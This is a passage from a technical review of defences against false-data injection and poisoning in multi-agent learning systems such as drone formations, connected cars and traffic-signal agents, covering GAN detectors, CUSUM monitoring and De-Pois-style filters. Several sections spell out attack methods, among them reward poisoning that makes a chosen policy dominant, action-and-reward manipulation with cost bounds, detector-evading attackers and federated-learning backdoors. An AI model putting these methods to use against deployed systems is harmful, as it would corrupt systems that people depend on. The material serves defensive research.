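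For the formation, the theorem requires a leader whose information reaches every other drone, directly or through others, and

$$K_P > 0, \qquad 0 < K_I < \min\{K_P^2\,\lambda,\; 2K_P^2\,a\}$$

where $\lambda$ and $a$ depend on how the drones are connected. In the experiments these were 2.0 and 0.2247. With $K_P$ at 5.33, $K_I$ had to stay below about 12.8, so 2.32 was well within the limit. The formation error then shrinks to a small range around zero, whose width is proportional to the largest remaining error in the linear model.

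The proof takes this remaining error to approach zero and cites the GAN theorem, which establishes only that it is bounded. The result therefore supports the claim that better linearisation gives a tighter formation, but not that the error disappears under attack. The networks in the flights also differed from those in the theorems:

| Part | In the proofs | In the flights |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Weighted sum of fixed functions | Two hidden layers of 50 neurons |
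| Discriminator | Linear | Two hidden layers of 15 neurons |
| Formation controller | PI with constant settings | PI with constant settings |

Wen and Feroskhan first tried a generator with ten polynomial functions. It met the conditions but could not fit strongly nonlinear behaviour well, so they replaced it with the larger network, for which a single minimum is no longer guaranteed.

### Three drones in wind

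The experiments used three small DJI Tello quadrotors, each with a Raspberry Pi running the formation controller. A motion-capture system measured their positions. One drone led, and the other two had to stay 1.5 metres from it along one horizontal axis and 1 metre to either side. A small wind tunnel and two fans produced winds of up to about 2 metres per second.

The researchers first trained the GAN on a model of the drone without disturbances. They then adjusted it on a real drone in the wind, but only for the two horizontal directions. They do not describe adjusting it for false data, so the flights probably tested the generator on a kind of disturbance it had not been trained on.

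Each test lasted four seconds, with random attacks between the first and third seconds. Each false signal was a constant plus a sine or cosine term, for example $2.1 - \cos t$ for the second drone and $1.5 + 0.5 \sin t$ for the third. The chance of a successful attack was 1 per cent on one channel and 2 per cent on another. If the program drew a new result 20 times a second, there would be a 30 per cent chance that no attack succeeded on either channel in those two seconds. The researchers added the false signals to the drones' controller inputs, so they did not need to break into the network.

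When the drones hovered in formation, the horizontal errors stayed within 0.05 metres despite the wind and the attacks, but the vertical error fluctuated significantly under attack. This difference suggests that adjusting the GAN to wind also helped against false data, although the drones' vertical response and controller settings also differed from the horizontal ones.

Wen and Feroskhan compared their GAN with three alternatives while the drones hovered, using the same PI settings and measuring errors along the windiest axis. A supervised network with the same structure had larger errors. A GAN with the original loss was less stable and could not hold the formation under attack. An extended state observer, which estimates a disturbance and subtracts it, did about as well as their GAN without attacks but handled sudden attacks less well. The results are given as graphs rather than average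 errors, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. The experiments also did not test a PI controller alone, which would have shown how much the GAN contributed.

### What carries over to learning agents

The flights show that a GAN can run on each drone without a central computer or data from the whole team. Only the generator has to run on board, and there is no alarm threshold to set. In a team trained by reinforcement learning, each drone's policy could choose the desired velocity in place of the PI controller, and the generator would keep the drone's response consistent. The policies would still need protection against false observations, which could lead them to choose a velocity that takes the drone to the wrong place even if it follows the command accurately.

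Reinforcement learning can also train the linearising controller itself. Westenbroek and colleagues did this for single robots, penalising the difference between the desired and actual response. After 104 minutes of training, a real robot arm with seven joints followed its target movements much more closely, though some error remained. The study did not use a GAN or include an attacker.

*Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning for Saturated Nonlinear Multi-Agent Systems Under FDI Attacks* (Vu and Doan, 2026) comes closer to a complete example, but does not use a GAN. Its formation controller learns by reinforcement while an attacker injects false data into the agents' control commands. Vu and Doan treat control as a game against the worst possible attack, and prove that the learning error and the formation error shrink to a bounded range within a time independent of the starting position.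 The attack must be bounded and have finite total energy, which excludes a constant false signal that never stops. They tested the controller only in simulation.

Proofs are therefore possible for agents that learn, but they have to cover the learning as well as the control. Wen and Feroskhan's formation theorem depends on constant PI gains and an almost linear response. A neural policy has no equivalent of $K_P$ and $K_I$ to check, and each update can change how it responds to an error. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) gives a way to certify a neural controller's stability, but only after training, with its weights fixed. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) repairs a safety certificate while adapting the policy, and recalculates the certificate's conditions after every update.

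Switching between versions of a policy can make a system unstable even if each version is stable by itself. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, therefore require a minimum time between switches. Suppose that under each controller, an initial error of 1 is at most $2 \times 0.9^t$ after $t$ steps. If the system switches after every step, this bound allows the error to grow by a factor of up to 1.8 each time. If it waits seven steps, the factor is at most about 0.96, so the error must shrink between switches. Nakamura and colleagues can calculate the waiting time because they choose from a fixed set of controllers already known to be stable. Reinforcement learning normally produces new policies without such a guarantee. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) aims to provide one by restricting each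 update so that every new policy keeps the system stable within a certified region.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that, in a team, updates to the other agents' policies also invalidate the standard convergence guarantees for single-agent learning. A stability certificate for one drone that assumes particular behaviour from its neighbours may likewise no longer hold after one of them updates its policy.

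## Detecting false reports from vehicles and fellow agents

The GAN on Wen and Feroskhan's drones corrects each drone's own movements, but it cannot detect false messages from neighbouring drones. A GAN trained on normal messages might detect them, but its discriminator learns only to distinguish real data from the generator's output, and an attacker's data may resemble neither.

### Why a discriminator can miss an attack

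*Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) describes this as the common critique of discriminator scores. The discriminator's performance also depends on when training stops. Early on, the generator's samples are almost random, so the discriminator learns only to reject obvious noise. As the generator improves, the discriminator's boundary tightens around the normal data and it detects anomalies better. Its performance then declines as its output approaches the ideal of one half for every input. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) changes the generator's training to counter this decline.

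Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, explain why discriminators often work anyway. A real training set contains a limited number of samples, while the generator's output covers a continuous range. They studied a Wasserstein GAN, whose critic may change its score by at most 1 per unit of distance, and proved that the best critic gives a generated sample $x$ the score

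$$D^*(x) = \max_i \big[\, D^*(x_i) - \|x - x_i\| \,\big]$$

where the $x_i$ are the training samples. The score therefore falls with distance from the training data. Suppose the training data are queues of 10 and 20 vehicles, with scores of 0 and 2, and the generator produces queues between 5 and 25. A queue of 12 scores −2, the higher of 0 − 2 and 2 − 8, and a queue of 25 scores −3. The formula does not cover a queue of 40, because the generator never produces one. The limit on the slope allows any score from −18 to 12 there, so a false count of 40 could score higher than every real one.

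Many GAN detectors therefore add a reconstruction error. An encoder compresses the input $x$, and the generator rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$. A typical anomaly score is

$$A(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \beta\, \|h(x) - h(\hat{x})\|^2$$

where $h$ stands for the values in the discriminator's last hidden layer and $\beta$ is a weight. Compression usually removes whatever is unusual about an anomaly, so the rebuilt version looks normal and differs from the input.

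A detector that relies on a GAN's generator only works if the generator can reproduce every kind of normal data. In *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018) trained an ordinary GAN on points in seven clusters, and the generator produced points from only one. A detector using that generator could raise false alarms for normal points in the other six. They switched to a Wasserstein GAN, a variant designed to avoid this problem.

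Another remedy is to combine several GANs. Han and colleagues train several generators and discriminators in random pairs, then average the anomaly scores from every possible pair. Three generators and three discriminators give nine scores, so one badly trained pair has less influence on the average.

Results were measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal sample. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In tests that treated each handwritten digit in turn as the anomaly, one single-GAN detector averaged 0.80 and another averaged 0.50. Ensembles generally did better than single models.

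### A GAN detector for messages between cars

Connected cars broadcast their position, speed, acceleration, heading and rate of turn about ten times a second. A digital signature proves which car sent a message, but not that its content is true. *VEHIGAN* (Shahriar, Ansari and colleagues) describes a GAN that detects false messages from cars with valid credentials, and *VADGAN* describes another. The vehicles in the *VEHIGAN* study move in a traffic simulator and do not learn from rewards, so they are not MARL agents.

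The system first converts each car's messages into 12 physically related values. For example, a car that reports a speed of 15 metres per second should move about 1.5 metres in the tenth of a second between messages. If its reported position changes by only 0.5 metres, at least one of the two reports is false. The discriminator, a convolutional network, receives these 12 values for the car's last ten messages, which cover about one second.

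Shahriar and colleagues simulated 3,000 seconds of honest traffic on Boston's roads, with about 1.02 million messages from 475 vehicles. They trained 60 Wasserstein GANs on this data, varying the size of the random input, the number of layers and the length of training. They kept the discriminators with the best average AUC on a validation set that included attacks. The GANs therefore learn from honest data alone, but choosing among them requires examples of attacks.

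In operation, the system picks some of the remaining discriminators at random for each check and averages their scores. It raises an alarm if this average exceeds the average of their thresholds, which come from the scores the discriminators gave to honest training data.

The test data contained 2.64 million messages and 35 kinds of false data. A quarter of the vehicles were malicious and sent false data all the time. The table shows the AUC for an ensemble of ten discriminators and for two simpler models that used the same 12 values.

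| False data | GAN ensemble | Autoencoder | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heading at right angles to the true one | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Constant heading and rate of turn | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Position shifted by a constant amount | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Average of all 35 kinds | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

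Shahriar and colleagues report that the GAN ensemble did best on 20 of the 35 kinds of attack. But in the rounded figures most of these are ties, and the ensemble beats every simpler method on only seven, five of which involve a false heading. It did badly on false accelerations, perhaps because the simulator produces noisy accelerations even for honest cars. Without the six acceleration attacks, the averages would be about 0.94 for the ensemble and 0.93 for each of the other two.

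The choice of input values mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder given the raw message data averaged 0.66, compared with 0.93 for the one given the 12 values. No method could detect a constant shift in position. A car that always reports itself 50 metres ahead of its true position still appears to move normally, so detecting the shift requires other information, such as a map.

A standard discriminator took around 40 milliseconds per check on a desktop processor, and a lightweight version took less than 0.4 milliseconds. A car within range of 50 others would receive 500 messages a second. Checking all 500 with five lightweight discriminators in turn could take up to a second, so on a busy road the car would have little time to spare unless it ran the checks in parallel.

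### Attacks on the detector itself

Shahriar and colleagues also let an attacker use the discriminators' gradients to alter the data. For these tests, they set the thresholds so that fewer than 1 per cent of honest samples raised an alarm.

One kind of attack alters honest data so that it looks false. The resulting false alarms could flood the authority that investigates them, or even cause it to revoke an honest car's credentials. When the attack changed the values by 1 per cent, single discriminators flagged about half of the honest samples, and at 2 per cent they flagged nearly all. Random noise of 1 per cent had no such effect.

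Changes computed against one discriminator affected the others little more than random noise did, which is the main argument for an ensemble. Under such an attack, the false-alarm rate mostly stayed below 5 per cent when at least two discriminators were in use, chosen from a pool of at least five. When the attacker knew every discriminator and targeted them all together, the rate still stayed below 5 per cent for most ensembles with at least five in use.

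The opposite attack, which tries to make false data look genuine, failed even against single discriminators. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the changes push the data even further from normal messages. But their attack takes only one step in the direction that initially lowers the anomaly score, so it can overshoot. An attacker who takes many small steps and recalculates the direction each time would be a harder test. The journal version, *VehiGAN*, describes an attacker who disguises false data in this general way and also reports that the detector is robust. In any case, an attacker who shifts every position by the same amount does not need to disguise the data.

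### Predicting what a teammate will do

A trained policy limits what an uncompromised agent is likely to do, much as physics limits what an honest car can plausibly report. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Kazari, Shereen and Dán, uses this to find compromised agents. The study includes trained MARL agents and an attacker, but no GAN. The attacker either controls one agent's actions directly or falsifies its observations, and in both cases the other agents can observe only the compromised agent's actions.

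Each agent runs a recurrent network for every teammate. From the agent's own observations so far, the network predicts the probability $p_t(a)$ of each action the teammate might take next. The teammate's actual action $a_t$ then receives a normality score:

$$z_t = \log \frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}$$

Suppose the northwest traffic signal predicts that the northeast one will give green to east–west traffic with probability 0.8 and to north–south traffic with probability 0.2. The score is 0 if the northeast signal chooses east–west and log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, if it chooses north–south. Over many such steps, the score averages about −0.28 for a normal signal and −1.11 for one whose choices an attacker always reverses. If both actions are equally likely, the score is 0 for either choice, so that step doesn't help detect an attack. The detector averages the scores over a window of recent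 steps and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in two StarCraft battles, a chase and a foraging game, with teams of three to ten agents. Against an attacker who chose the victim's actions to minimise the team's reward, the AUC was at least 0.98 in every game. When the attacker falsified the victim's observations instead, the AUC was 0.999 in both battles, 0.96 in the chase and 0.87 in foraging. In the ten-agent battle, detection took fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms.

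Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers to do damage while keeping the normality score high. In most games, these attackers could escape detection only by acting more like the original agent, and so did less harm. But in foraging, one attacker did as much harm as an unrestricted one and was detected only about 20 per cent of the time. They suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for the agents to predict one another, or that the game may require such precise cooperation that a small deviation ruins it.

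### Adding up small deviations

Many agents choose from a continuous range, such as a drone's speed, instead of a short list of actions. Dividing each part of a nine-part action into only three levels already gives 19,683 combinations. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025), the network instead predicts a Gaussian distribution, which takes 54 numbers for the same action. With a predicted mean $\mu_t$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$, the normality score becomes

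$$z_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_t - \mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (a_t - \mu_t)$$

If the prediction is correct, a normal agent's standardised deviation consists of $d$ independent standard normal variables, where $d$ is the number of components in the action. The sum of their squares has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. The score is this sum multiplied by $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so it has mean $-d/2$ and variance $d/2$. The mean therefore stays the same even though the predicted action changes at every step.

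A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test then looks for a lasting shift away from this mean. It keeps two running totals, one for scores that are too low and one for scores that are too high. The total for low scores is

$$c_t = \max\Big\{0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{-d/2 - z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}} - w\Big\}$$

where $w$ is an allowance for normal variation. The other total reverses the sign of the fraction. The detector raises an alarm when either total passes its threshold.

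For example, suppose an agent expects its neighbour to fly at 1 metre per second with a standard deviation of 0.2, but the neighbour keeps flying at 1.4. With $d = 1$, each step scores −2 instead of the expected −0.5. If $w = 0.5$, the total rises by 1.62 per step and passes a threshold of 5 on the fourth step. A gust of wind that causes only one such deviation would not raise an alarm. A neighbour that always flies at exactly 1 metre per second scores 0 at every step, which is above the expected average of −0.5. The other total then rises by 0.21 per step and raises an alarm on the 25th step, so an attacker that always chooses the most likely action is eventually detected.

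Kazari and colleagues tested this method in four simulated games. The table shows the results for two of them, one in which five robots carry a package together and one in which a team of four chases another agent. A higher reward is better for the team.

| Attack on one agent | Carrying: reward | Carrying: AUC | Pursuit: reward | Pursuit: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.7 | – | 37.6 | – |
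| Most harmful actions | −107.6 | 0.996 | 26.7 | 0.995 |
| Random actions | −75.6 | 0.995 | 30.4 | 0.677 |
| Small changes to normal actions | −42.7 | 0.674 | 34.7 | 0.884 |
| Harmful actions chosen to avoid detection | −89.6 | 0.954 | 30.1 | 0.912 |

The most harmful attack was almost always detectable, usually within five steps. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can remain undetected. The results from the pursuit game do not fully support this conclusion, because random actions did two thirds as much damage as the worst attack but were detected with an AUC of only 0.677.

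In a further test, each agent looked for anomalies in its own observations rather than in its teammates' actions. Against the most harmful attack, the AUC was only 0.61 in the carrying game and 0.55 in a chase game. The test used a Gaussian model, but it suggests that a GAN monitoring only an agent's own observations might give little warning of a compromised teammate. A detector that scores only actions will miss an agent that behaves normally while sending false messages.

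### How false alarms multiply

In both KTH studies, the false-alarm rate is the share of whole games without an attack in which the detector raises an alarm. *VEHIGAN* instead counts each one-second snapshot separately. The same 1 per cent therefore means very different things. If every check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and all checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm grows as follows:

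| Checks | Calculation | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, one step | $1 - 0.99^{10}$ | 9.6% |
| Ten agents that each check the other nine, one step | $1 - 0.99^{90}$ | 59.5% |
| One agent, 200 steps | $1 - 0.99^{200}$ | 86.6% |

To keep the risk of any false alarm at 1 per cent for a team of ten over 200 steps, each agent's detector could raise one on only about one step in 200,000. Estimating such a low rate takes far more clean data than a few hundred test games provide.

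Kazari and colleagues mention that a team could require two or more agents to agree before it treats a teammate as compromised. This would reduce the 59.5 per cent in the second row of the table to 3.4 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller, because a sudden but legitimate manoeuvre is likely to surprise several observers at once. A compromised agent might also escape detection if only one teammate is close enough to notice.

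The problem is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose an attack affects one step in 1,000, and the detector catches 95 per cent of attacked steps and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be genuine, so a team that excluded an agent after every alarm would mostly exclude healthy ones.

### Finding compromised traffic signals

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tested detection in larger teams of 25 and 100 simulated traffic signals. The signals are trained MARL agents that have learned which neighbours to listen to. The detector, which does not use a GAN, looks for signals whose behaviour or communication differs from the rest, such as one that keeps repeating the same action. The table compares the detector's AUC with that of a simple check for unusual observations, averaged over tests in which the attacker controlled 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the signals.

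| Attack | 25 signals: detector | 25 signals: simple check | 100 signals: detector | 100 signals: simple check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted queue data | 0.636 | 0.620 | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| Random noise in the observations | 0.488 | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.607 |
| Signal stuck on one action | 0.592 | 0.337 | 0.905 | 0.705 |
| Several signals act together | 0.607 | 0.380 | 0.889 | 0.713 |

The detector worked well only when there were 100 signals and the attacker controlled their actions. Against manipulated observations it was not much better than guessing, and with 100 signals the simple check did better. In its best result, with ten of 100 signals compromised, about eight of the ten it flagged were compromised. But Murimi gave the detector the number of signals to flag, which an operator would not know.

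Murimi also tried cutting communication with the flagged signals. This did not reliably improve traffic, and in one test with random noise it made the results significantly worse.

### No GAN detector for MARL agents so far

A brief literature search found no GAN detector tested on MARL agents under attack, though some work on drones comes close. Yang and Liu's *Attack-Resilient Connectivity Game for UAV Networks using Generative Adversarial Learning* uses a GAN-like contest between two drones and an attacker, but to keep the communication link open. *Flocking control and intrusion detection in UAV networks* uses a GAN to generate extra training data for an intrusion detector and, separately, MARL to coordinate a swarm.

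*Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies*, by Rudzītis and Chiumento, describes a way to filter false messages among three simulated drones without using a GAN. The filter identified false messages almost perfectly but reduced the average formation error by only 6.8 per cent. It replaces a suspect message with an average of recent ones, and Rudzītis and Chiumento suggest that a GAN might produce better replacements.

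A GAN could also help where a teammate has several normal options. Suppose a drone passes an obstacle equally often on the left, at −1, and on the right, at +1. A single Gaussian fitted to these actions has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Passing on either side then scores −0.5, while flying straight into the obstacle scores 0, the best possible score. A GAN could learn that the drone goes left or right but never straight ahead. But it gives no explicit probability, so the KTH formula for the expected score would not apply, and the threshold would have to come from recorded clean flights. A mixture of two Gaussians can represent both routes and also gives a probability, so it would be worth testing alongside the GAN.

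## Filtering poisoned experience during training

Detectors that monitor agents in operation help only if the agents learned from unaltered data. If an attacker altered that data, the agents may choose harmful actions without further interference, and a detector that compares their actions with their learned policies will find nothing unusual. A GAN could remove false records before the agents learn from them, but the evidence for this comes from separate fields. Studies of poisoned MARL include several learning agents and an attacker but no GAN. De-Pois and similar GAN filters are designed to counter data poisoning, but they protect classifiers and other models that do not learn from rewards.

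### How false records reverse a preference

In this example, the agent controlling the northwest traffic signal has a Q-value of −50 for green east–west and −49.5 for green north–south. It tries east–west and stores the result. The table extends the earlier Q-learning example, with the same discount of 0.9 and step size of 0.1.

| What the attacker changes | Recorded reward | Best value after the next observation | Value this record implies | New estimate for east–west | Preferred action |
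|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | −30 | −37 | −48.7 | East–west |
| The reward | −40 | −30 | −67 | −51.7 | North–south |
| The next observation | −10 | −60 | −64 | −51.4 | North–south |

Replacing the next observation with one that shows a traffic jam does almost as much damage as changing the reward. The four signals also share one reward, so a single false reward can disturb the updates of all four.

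Over many updates, the estimate settles near the average of the values that the records imply. If a share $p$ of the records for this action contains the false reward, that average is $-37 - 30p$. If the true value of north–south is −40, east–west looks worse as soon as $p$ exceeds 10 per cent. Only records of this action in this situation affect the estimate, so if the replay buffer holds 100,000 transitions but only 200 of this kind, 21 false ones are enough. The other signals then adapt to a neighbour that makes the wrong choice, so they can learn to cooperate with a bad policy even when their own records are accurate.

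### What an attacker can make a team learn

In offline MARL, agents learn from a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment. In *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker who edits the rewards in such a dataset can make a policy they choose a dominant strategy, so that each agent does best by following it whatever the others do.

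For example, suppose two traffic signals do best when both give green to east–west. An attacker wants both to choose north–south and changes the shared reward as follows.

| Northwest signal | Northeast signal | True reward | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| East–west | East–west | −10 | −30 |
| East–west | North–south | −30 | −29 |
| North–south | East–west | −30 | −29 |
| North–south | North–south | −20 | −20 |

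In the poisoned data, north–south is better for each signal whatever its neighbour chooses. Both signals therefore learn to choose it, and the team receives −20 instead of −10. The attacker did not alter the records of the target policy, and every false reward lies within the normal range.

The attacker does not need to know the learning algorithm, and standard linear programming software can find the smallest changes needed. However, the attacker can be certain of steering every learner only if the records cover every combination of actions in every state at every step. Attacking the agents jointly can also require much smaller changes than attacking each one separately. Wu and colleagues knew of no defence for this setting at the time. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) uses linear programming for the less demanding goal of making the target policy the unique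 Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

Agents that learn online, by acting in their environment, are harder to steer through rewards alone. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies an attacker who sits between the agents and their environment. An efficient attack has to leave the agents alone when they follow the target policy, or the total manipulation it needs grows in proportion to the training time. Liu and Lai constructed games in which an attacker who changes only rewards, and keeps them within the normal range, cannot attack efficiently. Such an attacker can succeed in games where all the rewards are close together.

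An attacker who can change both actions and rewards does not face this limit. Whenever an agent chooses a different action from the target, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of zero, the lowest possible. This steers any agents whose regret, the total reward they lose compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of steps. The attacker needs to know the target policy but nothing about the environment or the learning algorithm. The expected cost, which counts changed actions and the size of changed rewards, is at most

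$$\frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{min}}$$

where $m$ is the number of agents, $\mathcal{R}(T)$ a limit on each agent's regret after $T$ steps and $R_{min}$ the lowest average reward that the target policy gives any agent. With four agents, $R_{min} = 0.5$ and regret of at most $\sqrt{T}$, the cost is at most 1,600 over 10,000 steps and 16,000 over a million. A hundred times as much training costs the attacker only ten times as much, so false records can become rarer as training continues.

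This attack leaves a trace because the agent records the action it chose, but the next observation results from the action the attacker substituted. If a traffic signal records green for east–west but the north–south queue shrinks, a model of normal transitions could detect the mismatch.

An attacker who controls a fellow agent can mislead a learner without falsifying any data. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a learner receives a reward of 1 for matching its partner's action and a smaller fixed reward, say 0.6, for doing nothing. If the partner starts choosing between its two actions at random, matching yields only 0.5 on average, so the learner comes to prefer doing nothing. A filter for false data has nothing to remove. This attack is not always possible, and deciding whether it is possible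 is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known.

### Discarding transitions or generating new ones

A discriminator could filter a team's replay buffer by scoring each transition as a whole, with the observations, actions, reward and next observations of all the agents. Scoring each transition once, when it enters the buffer, takes the least computation. Scoring it again whenever the algorithm draws it takes more computation, but a newer discriminator can then detect a false record that an older one missed.

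Ordinary experience also changes as the agents learn. If queues averaged 25 vehicles early in training and average 8 later, a discriminator trained on the early records may flag this improvement as an anomaly. A conditional GAN could reduce this problem by learning which rewards and next observations normally follow particular observations and actions, because that relation depends on how traffic moves, whatever policies the signals use. But this works only if the GAN receives all the agents' actions, since the results also depend on what neighbouring agents do.

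Generated transitions could replace discarded ones. *Enhanced Experience Replay Generation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* by Huang, Ley and colleagues (2017) is an early precedent, though it aimed to speed up learning for a single agent, with no attacker. Their system adds another network to the GAN that learns how the reward and next state depend on the current state and action. Training penalises the generator when these parts of a generated transition are inconsistent with each other.

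Huang and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a simple game in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained the networks on 500 games played at random, then trained the agent on 6,000 batches of generated transitions before it started to play. Early learning was about 20 per cent faster than without this preparation and about 5 per cent faster than with an ordinary GAN.

Checking whether a reward fits its transition would help against poisoning only if the network learned the check from clean records. If 5 per cent of the training records have false rewards, a generator that has learned its data perfectly will put false rewards in 5 per cent of its output, and it can generate any number of records. For a team, the generator would also have to produce all the agents' data together, as in joint repair.

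### De-Pois

The most complete test of a GAN as a filter for poisoned data comes from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, start with a small set of trusted examples and proceed in three steps:

1. A conditional GAN generates more examples like the trusted ones. A separate network predicts each generated example's label, and its errors help train the GAN.
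2. A Wasserstein GAN trains on the trusted and generated examples together. Its critic becomes the filter.
3. The filter rejects any example that scores more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average for this clean set.

For one collection of small colour photographs, the scores had a mean of −0.573 and a standard deviation of 0.211, so the threshold was −0.986. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.5 per cent of clean examples fall below it. Checking 1,000 photographs took about a tenth of a second.

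Chen and colleagues tested De-Pois against four attacks. The table shows the share of examples that each defence classified correctly as clean or poisoned, with a poisoning rate of 20 per cent and trusted data equal to 20 per cent of the training set.

| Poisoned data | De-Pois | Best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered photographs with correct labels | 86.9% | 90.9% |
| Photographs made by an attacker's GAN | 78.3% | 63.6% |
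| Wrong labels | 92.9% | 84.0% |
| False records for a model that predicts house prices | 83.8% | 88.6% |

De-Pois did not always perform best, but it worked to some degree against every attack, while most of the other defences suit particular kinds, so it is useful to a defender who does not know which attack to expect. It was least accurate against poisoned examples from a GAN that the attacker had trained to make them hard to detect. De-Pois also does worse against an attacker who knows its design. Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022), in *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, altered handwritten digits to fool both the filter and the classifier behind it, and the two together then handled only 21 to 27 per cent of them correctly.

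De-Pois could be applied to a replay buffer by using the observations and actions in place of the label, and the reward and next observations in place of the image. Its experiments do not show whether the filter would be as accurate on transitions, where normal data is less distinct than normal images of a ship or a frog.

### Filtering updates instead of records

Traffic authorities in several cities might want to train a common model without sharing their data. They could use federated learning, in which each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated model to a server. The server combines the updates but never receives the data, so it can evaluate each client's update but cannot filter individual records.

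Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, use a conditional GAN to filter out poisoned client updates. The current shared model serves as the discriminator and stays fixed while the generator learns to make images that the model assigns to a given class. The server then tests every client's update on these images and discards the updates that do badly. The method needs no real images, but the shared model must be sound at the start.

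The simulation had 100 clients, and the server picked ten at random in each round. In a sign-flipping attack, malicious clients reverse their updates to make the model worse. In a backdoor attack, they train the model to give a wrong answer only when an image contains a small trigger pattern. The table shows results for handwritten digits. The fixed threshold is the same in every round, while the median threshold keeps the updates that score above that round's median.

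| Result | Malicious clients | No defence | GAN, fixed threshold | GAN, median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under sign flipping | 10% | 11% | 99% | 99% |
| Accuracy under sign flipping | 30% | 10% | 99% | 10% |
| Success rate of the backdoor | 10% | 91% | 92% | 0% |
| Success rate of the backdoor | 30% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The fixed threshold stopped the crude attack completely but did nothing against the backdoor, probably because the generated images contain no trigger and the altered model classifies them normally. The median threshold stopped the backdoor when there were few attackers. It fails in any round where attackers make up a majority of the ten clients, which happens in about four rounds of a 100-round training run when 30 clients are malicious. The best of the other thresholds still let the backdoor succeed 74 per cent of the time.

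*On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021), a survey, notes that GANs in federated learning need continual retraining because the data drift from round to round. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) presents an attack in which a GAN makes poisoned data look legitimate, and uses the consistency of such a GAN's output to help identify the attackers. *GShield* (2025) uses no GAN and learns what normal updates look like from an opening phase that it assumes is free of attackers.

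A brief literature search found no GAN defences in federated or multi-agent reinforcement learning, though it was too limited to rule them out. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a defence that gives each agent's policy credit according to its performance, without using a GAN. A server with a simulator could measure that performance directly, without generated test data. But a policy with a backdoor, such as one that makes a traffic signal misbehave only in one rare traffic pattern, could pass this test too.

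### What a good filter removes

Suppose a replay buffer contains 100,000 transitions, 5 per cent of them poisoned. A filter catches 90 per cent of the poisoned transitions and wrongly discards 5 per cent of the clean ones.

| Transitions | Clean | Poisoned | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 95,000 | 5,000 | 5% |
| Discarded | 4,750 | 4,500 | 48.6% |
| Kept | 90,250 | 500 | 0.55% |

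Filtering cuts the poisoned share by about nine tenths, but just over half of the transitions it discards are clean. Losing a random 5 per cent of clean experience would hardly matter, since the agents have plenty more.

However, the loss is unlikely to be random, because a filter that looks for unusual data discards unusual experience first. Suppose 1,000 of the clean transitions follow road accidents, and the filter discards 600 of these along with 4,150 ordinary ones. Its overall false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent, but the agents have lost most of their clean data about accidents.

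This can help the attacker. If 100 of the poisoned transitions imitate accidents and the filter catches only half of them, the poisoned share of the accident records rises from 9 per cent (100 of 1,100) to 11 per cent (50 of 450). In the first example, false rewards reversed the signal's preference once the poisoned share reached 10 per cent. If the same values apply after accidents, the filter would cause the agents to learn the wrong action when they would otherwise have learned the right one.

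Successful teamwork is also rare at first. If four signals choose at random between two actions, they have a 1 in 16 chance of finding the right combination and a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it three times in a row. The team learns most from these first successes, but they look least like the rest of the buffer, so a filter may reject them. The De-Pois experiments point to the same problem, because the filter became less accurate when the trusted data lacked some kinds of image. A generator is a poor source of replacements for rare transitions because it has few or no examples to learn from.

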